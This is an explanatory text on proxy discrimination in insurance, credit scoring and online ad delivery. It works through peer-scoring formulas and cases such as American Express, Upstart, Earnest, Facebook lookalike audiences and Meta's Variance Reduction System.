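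Price quotes don't show whether an insurer is willing to sell a policy. In 2025 the Maryland Insurance Administration found that Erie Insurance had encouraged its agents to reject qualified applicants, a practice the company called "front line underwriting". As a result, Erie wrote and renewed fewer policies in urban ZIP codes, particularly in Baltimore. Insurance Journal's *Maryland Regulator Takes Action Against Erie Insurance Over Discrimination Claims* (2025) reports that Erie cut commissions for agents whose customers' claims were too high relative to premiums, or dropped those agents, even if the customers met its standards. An agent in Baltimore thus had a reason to avoid certain neighbourhoods without any instruction about race. Erie denied discriminating but chose not to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Takes Action Against Erie Insurance Over Bias Claims* (2025).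 The company had not disclosed the incentives in its state filings, so a study of filed prices would have missed them.

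## Lending decisions based on similar people's repayment

An insurer that smooths its territories charges drivers partly for their neighbours' claims. Lenders can do something similar through peer-similarity scoring, which judges a person by the recorded behaviour of people who resemble them. These peers might live in the same district, shop at the same stores, have attended the same college or be the applicant's friends. In a report on big data, the FTC (2016) describes the general technique as assuming that a person has the qualities of others who look statistically similar.

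Every credit score relies on data about other people. An ordinary score drops after a missed payment because past borrowers who missed payments often went on to default. The kind of similarity matters, though. An ordinary score compares applicants with past borrowers who handled debt the same way, while a peer-similarity score may compare them with people who only used the same shop or attended the same school, even if the applicants have repaid every debt on time.

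### The blending formula

The lender decides what makes two people peers and works out how often the applicant's peers have defaulted. It then combines that rate with the applicant's own record:

predicted risk = w × own + (1 − w) × peers

Here "own" is the default risk estimated from the applicant's record, "peers" is the default rate among similar people, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose two applicants each have an "own" risk of 2%, but one applicant's peers default at a rate of 4% and the other's at 12%.

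| | Peers default at 4% | Peers default at 12% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin file (w = 0.2) | 3.6% | 10% | 6.4 points |
| Thick file (w = 0.9) | 2.2% | 3% | 0.8 points |

A lender that refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 5% would turn down only the applicant with a short credit history and risky peers. The same person would get the loan if they had a longer credit history.

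One common rule sets the weight on the applicant's own record at w = n/(n + k), where n is the number of months in the record and k is a constant. If k is 24, six months of payments gives a weight of 0.2, and the weight takes 18 years to reach 0.9. Lenders have good reason to give short records little weight, because many people who eventually default also pay on time for six months.

The value of k, which sets how much weight the group's average gets relative to a person's own record, should depend on how much the group's members differ. If everyone who shops at a store has about the same risk, the store's average is a good guide to each customer and k should be high. It should be lower when customers range from very safe to very risky, so that even a short personal record counts for more. A lender that sets k too high will treat careful people in risky groups as worse borrowers than they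 are.

### Homophily

Peer averages can track race because people tend to be connected to, and to resemble, others of their own group, a tendency called homophily. Suppose that 12% of Black borrowers and 4% of white borrowers default, perhaps because of a difference in savings. Suppose also that 80% of each Black applicant's peers are Black, compared with 20% of each white applicant's peers. The peer default rate is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4% for a Black applicant and 5.6% for a white one.

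If the two applicants have identical records, the gap between their predicted risks is

gap = (1 − w) × (difference in the Black share of peers) × (difference in default rates)

The gap is 0.8 × 0.6 × 8, or about 3.8 points, for someone with a thin credit file, and about 0.5 points for someone with a thick one. The product 0.6 × 8 has the same form as the omitted-variable bias in a location estimate, with the racial make-up of a person's peers replacing that of their district. The gap disappears if both groups have the same mix of peers or default at the same rate.

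As with a postcode, the score penalises Black applicants who have ample savings and white applicants whose peers are mostly Black.

Some kinds of peer group probably track race more closely than others. In the phone-location data, people mixed more in shops than in schools, so the customers of one supermarket may be a fairly weak proxy for race and the former students of one college a strong one. But a card issuer sees every shop a customer uses, and the combination could reveal much more.

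### Judged by other shoppers

In January 2009, during the banking crisis, ABC News reported that American Express was lowering some customers' credit limits partly because of where they shopped. UPI described the case of Kevin Johnson of Atlanta, whose limit fell from $10,800 to $3,800. American Express told him in a letter that one reason was that other customers who used their cards where he had recently shopped had "a poor repayment history". The company gave other reasons too, so we can't tell from the letter how much of the cut was due to this one.

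ABC pointed out that careful people might switch to discount stores in a recession and lose credit as a result. If someone with a thick file and a 2% personal risk moved from a store with a 4% default rate to one with a 12% rate, the blending formula would raise their estimated risk from 2.2% to 3%, even though they had started to spend less.

American Express dropped the practice two days after the broadcast. Cuomo and Shaylor (2009), in *'GMA' Gets Answers*, report that the company admitted using "shopping patterns" as a contributing factor but said it had stopped because this was "confusing to card members". It also said it had never had a list of blacklisted merchants. That may well be true, but if a peer-scoring model calculates a default rate for each shop's customers, some shops will count against people without anyone having listed them.

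In a June 2008 complaint, the FTC (2008) alleged that the lender CompuCredit secretly cut the credit limits of customers who used their Aspire Visa cards for certain purposes. Its "behavioral" scoring model penalised cash advances, which the company had advertised, and payments to marriage counsellors, tyre repair shops, bars, pool halls, pawnshops and massage parlours, among others. In some cases, CompuCredit reduced a limit to less than the customer already owed and then charged a fee for exceeding it.

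The complaint concerned deception, not discrimination. It described a model that reacted to the customer's own purchases, and didn't mention how other customers of the same counsellor or tyre shop had repaid. Still, judging customers by their own purchases is close to judging them by other people's repayment. Paying a marriage counsellor doesn't in itself show that a person will default, so unless a lender guesses, it can learn that such payments predict default only from what happened to other people who made them.

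CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC (2008) estimated the company would credit more than $114 million to customers' accounts. That sum mainly reflects a separate allegation about hidden fees, which could use up $185 of a $300 credit limit. The settlement required CompuCredit to advertise its cards honestly but didn't stop it from scoring people by their purchases.

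### How common the practice was

Congress responded to these reports by ordering a study. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* (2010) drew on a mandatory survey of 175 card issuers. Six of them had cut limits in the previous three years because of where customers shopped, what kinds of purchases they made or who their mortgage lender was.

| Information used to cut limits | Issuers, 2006–2009 | Cardholders affected, 2007–2009 |
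|---|---|---|
| Broad type of purchase | 5 | 124,485 |
| Mortgage lender | 3 | 107,777 |
| Identity of the merchant | 3 | 90,388 |
| Location of the purchase | 1 | 12,380 |
| Any of these | 6 | 323,714 |

One unnamed issuer had used a method much like the one in American Express's letters. It assessed a cardholder by how well other cardholders with similar credit characteristics who had used the same merchants had repaid. Some of its merchant codes identified a single store and therefore a location. The issuer used anonymous codes instead of names, but this wouldn't have prevented a racial effect, just as renaming a market segment wouldn't.

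The mortgage cases were also a form of peer scoring. One issuer considered it a bad sign if a cardholder's mortgage came from a lender whose other borrowers were repaying poorly, so a homeowner who had never missed a payment could lose credit because of those borrowers.

By November 2009 only two issuers still considered this sort of information, and both used only the broad type of purchase. They reviewed about 35 million cardholders that month and cut about 340,000 credit limits, but fewer than 1,900 of those cuts were partly or wholly due to the type of purchase. Issuers told the Federal Reserve that bad publicity had put them off using it. The Federal Reserve warned that a ban could prevent useful innovations, and said that card companies needed purchase details to detect fraud.

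In *CRL Comments On "Report to the Congress"*, the Center for Responsible Lending argued that the survey undercounted the people affected. It estimated that more than half of American households might have a card from an issuer that took account of where people shopped or what they bought. That estimate includes everyone the practice could have affected, whether or not they lost credit. But the Center's criticism of the counting method is convincing. The survey counted cardholders as affected only if the issuer's notice to them listed the practice among the up to four main reasons for its decision. It missed people whose scores were lowered by a peer average that was not one of those reasons. It also missed people whose limits would have risen if they had shopped elsewhere.

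The Center for Responsible Lending also objected that the Federal Reserve had largely failed to examine the effect on minorities. The researchers did compare limit cuts by race, using updated records from the Federal Reserve's 2007 study of credit scores. Between June 2007 and December 2008, 11.1% of minority cardholders had a limit cut, compared with 7.9% of non-Hispanic white cardholders. In census tracts where minorities made up over 80% of residents, the figure was 12%. But these figures include cuts made for any reason, such as missed payments, and are not adjusted for differences in credit risk. Peer scoring contributed to too few of the cuts for its effect to show in these figures.

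### A group average without a personal record

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* (2019) gives the fullest account of a Finnish case in which a credit company judged a man almost entirely by statistics about groups. In July 2015, Svea Ekonomi refused the man, who was in his thirties, credit to buy building materials online. He had no recorded payment defaults, and the company hadn't asked about his income. An outside scoring service had rated him by his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence.

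The service calculated how common poor credit records were in each group and awarded points accordingly. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers received fewer than Swedish speakers. The man was a Finnish speaker from a sparsely populated rural area. If he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, he would have had enough points for the loan.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi on 21 March 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), a presentation from the network of European equality bodies, reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and threatened a fine of €100,000 unless the company changed its policy within six months. Svea Ekonomi argued that no outside body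 should set its lending criteria. It announced an appeal but never filed one. In a separate case, Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered the company to explain to the complainant the logic behind its automated decision.

The case is better evidence about the use of group statistics than about racial discrimination. Finnish speakers are the majority in Finland, and the non-discrimination ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, told Equinet that the case showed "anybody can be discriminated against". Svea Ekonomi's score also used sex and language openly, rather than through a hidden proxy.

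Default rates often differ between places, so the tribunal went further than it needed to when it said that nobody's ability to repay could be inferred from where they lived, even with statistics. The stronger objection is that the company refused the applicant without looking at his own finances.

According to AlgorithmWatch, the ombudsman holds that statistics about a group must not outweigh facts about the individual. In the blending formula, this means w must be at least 0.5. The two applicants with a 2% personal risk would then score at most 3% and 7%, so their peers' repayment records could still determine which of them got a loan.

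### Colleges as peer groups

A college is a natural peer group for a lender because its former students are easy to identify and their average income or repayment is often on record. A borrower's college can also reveal a lot about their race, because the students at some American colleges are overwhelmingly Black or Hispanic.

Upstart, an online lending platform launched in 2014, uses education data to assess borrowers, particularly those with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged borrowers from colleges serving mainly minority students more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That month, senators asked six companies how they used education data. A U.S. Senate review lists Upstart and the student-loan company Earnest among the six.

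That December, Upstart agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that, before the testing began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income.

Upstart also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group. It compared each of these colleges with the average for these colleges, and every other college with the average for the others. Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at these colleges and $60,000 at the others. If graduates of one of these colleges earn $44,000, which is 10% above the average, Upstart would treat it like one of the other colleges whose graduates earn $66,000.

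This adjustment removes the average difference between the two sets of colleges, but not every racial difference. A college with 75% Black students falls below the threshold, so Upstart compares its graduates with those of mostly white colleges. An applicant's assessment also still depends partly on what other graduates earn.

The monitor found no single input that acted as a close proxy for race, meaning an input that is useful solely or largely because it correlates with race. However, the test covered inputs one at a time, and Relman Colfax acknowledges that the model might combine several of them into a proxy.

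In an earlier report with the same title, Relman Colfax (2022) did find that Upstart approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. If Upstart approved half of the white applicants, for example, it approved fewer than 45% of the Black applicants. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some differences in interest rates, but these were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern.

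These comparisons don't adjust for creditworthiness, so they don't show that college data caused the gap. Upstart's model also uses conventional credit information, which differs by race on average. In a statement reported by National Mortgage News, Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge" and blamed it partly on credit scores. The monitor thought a different model could have narrowed the gap with little loss of accuracy, but Upstart rejected the standard behind this recommendation, saying it would reduce accuracy too much.

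Earnest's case involved a more direct use of peers' repayment. According to a 2025 *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, until 13 September 2017 the company's model for refinancing student loans included each college's cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Applicants with higher overall scores received better interest rates.

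The office alleged that the default rate was more likely to count against Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's staff had chosen the model's inputs and weights themselves, expecting them to predict default, so the office wasn't alleging that an algorithm had discovered a proxy. It also didn't allege that anyone had picked the default rate to exclude people by race.

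Earnest denies breaking the law, but it agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using default rates and college rankings in its models. The payment also settled other allegations, including one that Earnest automatically refused immigrants without a green card, so the amount doesn't measure the harm done by using default rates. The settlement doesn't give the size of the racial gap.

Earnest had less need for a peer average than most lenders. Many people who refinance a student loan have been repaying it for years, so Earnest could have relied mainly on applicants' own records.

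The settlement also supports the criticism of the Federal Reserve's survey. When Earnest's staff rejected an application, they chose the reasons given in the applicant's notice from a menu that at times left out some of the education variables. The office alleged that if the real reason was missing, they picked another. An applicant refused because of their college's default rate might never have learned why, and a survey based on such notices would have missed that applicant.

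### Friends as peers

A lender could apply the same formula to an applicant's friends on a social network. Friends may be more informative than fellow shoppers, because they often work in the same industry or town and lose their jobs at the same time. Protected attributes such as sexual orientation can also be inferred from who an applicant's friends are.

Averages for friends are much less stable than averages for a college or shop. If an applicant has ten friends and one defaults, the peer default rate rises by ten percentage points. For someone with a thin file (w = 0.2), this adds eight points to the predicted risk. One default among a shop's 10,000 customers would have almost no effect.

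People can also change their friends more easily than their old college. Suppose an applicant with a 2% personal risk has eight friends with a 2% risk and two with a 12% risk. The friends' average is 4%, so with a thin file the applicant scores 3.6%. If the applicant removes the two riskier friends from the network, the score falls to 2%, although the applicant's finances have not changed. The two people removed lose a low-risk friend, so their own scores may get worse. If many people did this, the scoring would increase the existing separation between people with good and poor records, leaving those with poor records connected mainly to one another.

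The European Union has largely barred lenders from using social-network data. Its 2023 consumer credit directive requires lenders to assess people on their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. According to a European Parliament summary, social networks don't count as an external source for this purpose. The directive's text, reproduced by Lawplayer, also forbids lenders to process social-network data held in credit databases. The rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. The ban doesn't cover the kinds of peer data that Upstart and American Express used, because colleges and shops aren't social networks.

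### The case for peer data

The best argument for peer data is that it can help people who have no credit record. A lender that knows nothing about an applicant has to use the average default risk for all such applicants, and if that average is too high, it will refuse them all. Peer data could identify the safer applicants.

Whether this happens depends on what the lender would otherwise have done. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people without credit records apply for loans. For 700 of the white applicants and 300 of the Black applicants, the default rate among their peers is 4%. For the rest, the rate is 12%. The average across all 2,000 applicants is 8%.

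| Lender's rule | Approved without peer data | Approved with peer data |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone above 5% | Nobody | 700 white, 300 Black |
| Refuse anyone above 10% | Everybody | 700 white, 300 Black |

The strict lender uses peer data to approve 1,000 people it would otherwise have refused, including 300 Black applicants, and nobody is worse off. The lenient lender uses the same data to refuse 1,000 people it would otherwise have approved, 700 of whom are Black. Both lenders end up approving the same people, with a gap of 40 percentage points between the two groups' approval rates. American Express was in the lenient lender's position, since it used other shoppers' repayment to take credit away from existing customers.

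Supporters often cite evidence about alternative data in general, much of which isn't about peers. The FTC's 2016 report gives the example of RiskView, a score from the data company LexisNexis that uses information such as education, professional licences and property. The score could help someone who has no conventional credit record but has a licence or owns a car. These are facts about the applicant, but a lender still learns how well they predict repayment from how other licence holders and car owners have repaid.

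Upstart says its model is more inclusive than the methods banks have long used. To examine such claims, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had the company compare its model with a traditional one that, according to the CFPB, used neither alternative data nor machine learning. This comparison can show whether alternative data and machine learning together widen access to credit, but not whether information about an applicant's college contributes to that effect.

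A lender could use peer data only to approve applicants it would otherwise refuse. This would keep the benefit for people without records and avoid the harm in the second row, but the lender would still approve more white applicants than Black ones, as the strict lender does. As each new borrower built up a record, the lender could raise w and rely less on their peers.

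## Advertising to people who resemble existing customers

Many people apply for a loan, job or flat only because they saw an advertisement. On a platform such as Facebook, an ad's audience can become racially skewed at three points. The advertiser chooses whom to target and may exclude whole ZIP codes. The platform may then expand a list of the advertiser's customers into a lookalike audience, a larger group of people who resemble them. Finally, the platform's delivery algorithm decides who in that audience sees the ad.

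The effects multiply, as in this invented city with equal numbers of Black and white users:

| Stage | Black users left | White users left | White users per Black user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| The advertiser excludes some ZIP codes | 60,000 | 90,000 | 1.5 |
| The platform selects people who resemble customers | 6,000 | 18,000 | 3 |
| The delivery algorithm shows the ad | 1,800 | 7,200 | 4 |

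If a law banned only the exclusion of ZIP codes and nothing else changed, white users would still be 2.7 times as likely as Black users to see the ad.

### Targeting by ethnicity and ZIP code

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities", a targeting option Facebook offered. Facebook then banned some targeting options for housing ads. But Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination through optimization* that advertisers could still exclude people by location or upload their own lists of whom to include.

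The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in March 2018. In a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. The same month, the US housing department charged Facebook with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination. The department's case covered the delivery of ads as well as their targeting. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that the delivery system discriminated.

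### How a platform builds a lookalike audience

An advertiser who wants a lookalike audience uploads details of existing customers, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and Facebook matches them to user accounts. Facebook then identifies "common qualities" among these users and selects other people who share them. The advertiser chooses a country and an audience size, from 1% to 10% of the country's population. A lookalike audience depends on who one advertiser's customers have been, whereas a data company defines a geodemographic segment once for all its clients.

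A simplified version of the calculation shows how race can affect who is selected. Suppose a platform has 500,000 Black and 500,000 white users, and 90% of a lender's customers are white because it used to have branches only in white suburbs. On the platform, 30% of white users and 6% of Black users follow a page about a district called Northside. The lender's customers follow the page at the same rates as other people of their race. Since most of them are white, 27.6% of customers follow it, compared with 18% of all users. The platform therefore treats following the page as a trait customers share. If it selects the page's 180,000 followers, 83% of them will be white.

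Suppose a second page has the same rates, and that within each racial group the followers of one page are no more likely than anyone else to follow the other. Then 46,800 people follow both pages, and 96% of them are white. By combining the two pages, the platform has produced an audience that is whiter than the lender's own customers. Neither page has anything to do with borrowing. They help the platform find people like the customers only because following them is correlated with race, so this is proxy discrimination even though nobody chose the pages in order to discriminate.

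### Removing the demographic inputs

The 2019 settlement also required Facebook to change its lookalike tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, could not use several profile fields, including age, gender, religious and political views, school and ZIP code. It could still use people's online behaviour, which was the only data the platform needed in the Northside example.

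Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested how much difference this made. They drew random lists of 10,000 Black voters and 10,000 white voters from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. They then uploaded each list and requested both an ordinary Lookalike Audience and a Special Ad Audience.

Facebook doesn't report an audience's racial make-up, so the researchers also uploaded lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters and used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach in a day to measure how much each list overlapped with a lookalike audience. For example, if an ad could reach 81,000 people on the large white list, and excluding that list cuts the lookalike audience's reach from 397,000 to 360,000, then the audience includes about 37,000 of those 81,000 people, or 46%.

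| Source list | Tool | Share of large Black list included | Share of large white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

Removing the profile fields did not shrink the racial gap, which rose from 45 to 50 percentage points for audiences built from Black voters and stayed at about 25 for those built from white voters. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the skew persisted in the Special Ad Audiences, though it was slightly smaller.

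These figures cover only people on the North Carolina lists. The race of most members of each audience is unknown, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the racial results suggestive, not conclusive. Their evidence on gender is firmer, because Facebook reports the gender of the people who see an ad. When the source list was all female, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the ordinary tool and 91.2% of those who saw it through the modified one.

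They also imitated an employer looking for people like its own staff. They generated millions of possible addresses at Facebook's email domain, 11,000 of which matched user accounts, and built a Special Ad Audience from the matches. When they aimed a general job ad at this audience, 88% of the people who saw it were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. The researchers don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The tool worked as agreed, but it could still pick up the information in the deleted fields from people's behaviour.

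### Google's browsing cohorts

Grouping people by similar behaviour doesn't always divide them by race. In 2020 Google proposed a system called FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts) to replace third-party cookies, which let advertising companies follow people from one website to another. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) describes how it worked in a 2021 trial. The browser converted the list of websites a person had visited in the past seven days into a code, and similar lists tended to get the same code. A central server grouped the codes into 33,872 cohorts of at least 2,000 people each. Advertisers could choose ads by cohort without seeing anyone's browsing history.

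Google dropped about 2.3% of the cohorts because their members were unusually likely to visit sensitive websites, such as medical or religious ones. It didn't check whether cohorts differed by race. To find out, Berke and Calacci applied the same method to a year of browsing records from over 90,000 American devices, with data on each household's race and income. They drew samples that matched the US population and, because the samples were small, used cohorts of about 30. One of their tests flagged any cohort in which a racial group's share was more than ten percentage points above its share of the population. Black users made up 13% of the sample, so a cohort was flagged if more than 23% of its users were Black.

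Some small cohorts will exceed such a limit by chance. If people joined cohorts at random, about 9% of 30-person cohorts would be more than 23% Black. Berke and Calacci therefore compared their results with random grouping and found no distinguishable difference for either race or income.

They found this surprising because the websites people visited did differ significantly by race. The differences may have been too small to shape the cohorts, or FLoC may have grouped people by interests unrelated to race. It may also have been generally bad at grouping people by their browsing, in which case a better algorithm could have revealed more about race. A lookalike tool could also pick up race from its list of existing customers, which FLoC did not have. The tool looks for whatever distinguishes the people on that list, and the list may already be skewed.

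FLoC could also have let companies track individuals, because a person's cohort changed over time and the sequence of cohorts over four weeks was unique for more than 95% of devices. Advertisers also worried about how to interpret the cohort numbers, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). Google abandoned FLoC in 2022 in favour of another system, Topics.

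### How delivery becomes skewed

Even a racially balanced audience can produce a skewed result, because few advertisers pay to reach everyone in it. Each time Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

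total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose an advertiser bids $2 for a click and its ad has a quality score of 0.01. The ad's total value is 0.09 for a user with a 4% chance of clicking and 0.05 for a user with a 2% chance. If the best rival ad scores 0.07 in both auctions, only the first user sees the advertiser's ad. When the platform predicts less interest from one racial group, fewer people in that group see the ad, and those who miss it include people who would have been interested.

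Competition between advertisers can also skew who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues ran the same Facebook ad with different budgets and found that over 55% of the people who saw it were men when the budget was very low, but under 45% were when it was high. This is probably because other advertisers compete harder to reach women, so an ad with a small budget reaches mostly men.

The researchers inferred viewers' race from their location. Facebook reports which television market area an ad's viewers are in, so the researchers uploaded lists of about 900,000 white voters from Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington, and about 892,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. They could then count viewers in Charlotte as Black and those in Raleigh as white. About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen areas, whose race they couldn't infer.

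The researchers ran ads for 11 kinds of job at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. The audience that saw the lumber job ads was 72% white and 90% male, while the audience for the taxi driver ads was 75% Black and the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% female. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the job ads faced the same competition.

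The researchers ran each housing ad twice, swapping the areas from which they drew Black and white voters, so that a difference between cities wouldn't look like a racial one. The audience ranged from 51% Black for cheap houses for sale to about 73% Black for luxury rentals. A general ad for Google's search page reached an audience that was about 72% Black. The luxury rental ad was therefore close to normal for this audience, while the ad for cheap houses skewed towards white users.

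Facebook seems to have used the ad itself to predict who would be interested, before users had reacted. In a separate test of gender, Ali and colleagues made images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the picture. The audience was about 60% men for images of stereotypically male interests and about 45% men for images of stereotypically female interests, much like the audiences for the visible versions.

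The experiments show that Facebook's choices could skew an ad's audience without any instruction from the advertiser. They don't show how often this happened to other companies' ads, or whether the predictions relied on proxies for race or on interests that merely correlated with it.

### The Variance Reduction System

In 2022 the U.S. Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the delivery of housing ads, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on information related to users' race and sex. Under a settlement that took effect on 27 June 2022, Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and built a Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

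The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. It counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears. A group's eligible share is its share of all the impressions that the ad's target audience received from any advertiser in the past 30 days. Its actual share is its share of this ad's impressions. The gap, which the settlement calls variance, is

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − actual share|

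This has the same form as the dissimilarity index. Here is an invented ad:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 20% | 15% | 55% | 10% |
| Actual share | 8% | 12% | 72% | 8% |
| Difference (points) | 12 | 3 | 17 | 2 |

The differences add up to 34 points, and the variance is half that, 17%. To remove it, Meta would have to move 17% of all impressions from white users to the other groups.

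The VRS does this by changing the advertiser's bid. In the auction example, the user with a 2% chance of clicking had a total value of 0.05, too low to beat the rival's 0.07. If the system doubles the bid for that user, the value rises to 0.09 and the ad wins.

Meta measures the racial gap with BISG, which estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. The part of the system that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, but not the user's race. It can raise bids for Black users only if that summary contains information about race. This kind of redundant encoding may also have helped cause the skew that the system is meant to correct.

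The settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% for race in 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and for sex in 91.7% of those ads. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance, and court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit ads.

The VRS corrects only the delivery stage. If an advertiser uploads a customer list that is 90% white, the eligible audience will also be about 90% white, and the system is designed to preserve that share. In the city described at the start of this section, perfect correction would reduce the ratio of white to Black viewers from 4:1 to 3:1.

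### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running pairs of identical ads, one with the VRS and one without. They used ads for things such as golf, hair products and colleges, and switched the system on by labelling one ad in each pair as housing. Across 36 pairs, half of which tested race and half gender, they found the following:

- **Race:** Without the VRS, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.
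- **Gender:** The variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.
- **Reach and cost:** Ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12% higher.

The racial result is encouraging but partly circular, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average audience of the ads that used the VRS. Their test shows that the system delivers very different ads to audiences with a similar racial mix, but not that this mix is the one the settlement requires.

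The system worked much less well outside housing. Without it, the hair-product ad went to an audience that was 60–65% Black. That share fell to 43–44% when the researchers labelled the ad as housing, but only to 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. They tested only one ad this way, on three audiences, but the result suggests that Meta applied a weaker standard where the settlement didn't bind it.

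Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's targets. Because the settlement counts impressions rather than people, Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and record perfect equality. Meta could also meet the 81% target by correcting only the smaller ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. The researchers don't show that Meta did either. They did find that narrowing the gap can leave both groups worse off. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it when the VRS was on.

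They proposed splitting an ad's budget between demographic groups instead, and found that this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried a version of this on Google with a state agency whose ads for small-business support had gone disproportionately to men. Google lets advertisers target men or women, but they can't directly target people whose gender Google can't infer. A simple split would leave those people out, so Corpus and Koenecke designed theirs to include them, and it still reduced the skew. Advertisers can't easily copy the method for housing, jobs or credit, because American platforms forbid them to target those ads by demographic group, so the platform would have to split the budget itself.

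### The case over college ads

The VRS does not cover education, which is the subject of the main recent lawsuit. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., sued Meta on 11 February 2025, alleging that it steers for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users and public college ads disproportionately to white users. The case followed a Princeton study that found this pattern even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

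On 24 July 2025 the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss any of the claims against Meta, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. The court held that the allegations, if proven, would amount to both disparate treatment and disparate impact under the city's human rights law.

Meta says it shows people the ads most relevant to them. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, argues that this is no defence, because a group's lower average interest doesn't justify withholding an opportunity from a member who would want it. Brody led the legal team that developed the case, and so is not a neutral observer.

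## Delivery, prices and services set by location

A retailer that decides where to deliver or what to charge usually considers its costs, local demand and the nearest competitor. In a segregated city, a rule based on any of these can give Black and white customers different service, even though none of them is about race.

Outsiders can often show that such a pattern exists, because anyone can type ZIP codes into a website. They have a much harder time checking whether the firm's reason explains it, because the firm usually holds the data on costs and demand.

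### Amazon's same-day map

In April 2016 Bloomberg compared census data with the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to members of Prime, a subscription that then cost all members $99 a year. MIT Technology Review (2016) reports that in cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service.

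Amazon said it had started with the ZIP codes where Prime members were most concentrated. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg acknowledged that it had no evidence of Amazon using race to choose areas. An invented city shows how a rule about members could produce a gap of this size:

| ZIP code | Prime members | Black households | White households |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
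| West | 4,500 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| East | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| South | 2,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

If the retailer launches only where it has at least 4,000 members, it serves North and West, which contain 60% of white households and 33% of Black households. It also leaves out 5,000 members in East and South who pay the same fee as everyone else.

This is a disparate impact, but it may not be proxy discrimination. The number of members is useful to the retailer because vans cost less per parcel where more people order, whoever they are. The effect could still grow. Same-day delivery makes membership more attractive in North and West, so a retailer that applied the rule again a year later might find even less reason to expand. An extract from Bloomberg's article, posted by CrystalDave (2016) in *We offer every customer the same price*, warned that such calculations can reinforce existing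 inequality in access to shops.

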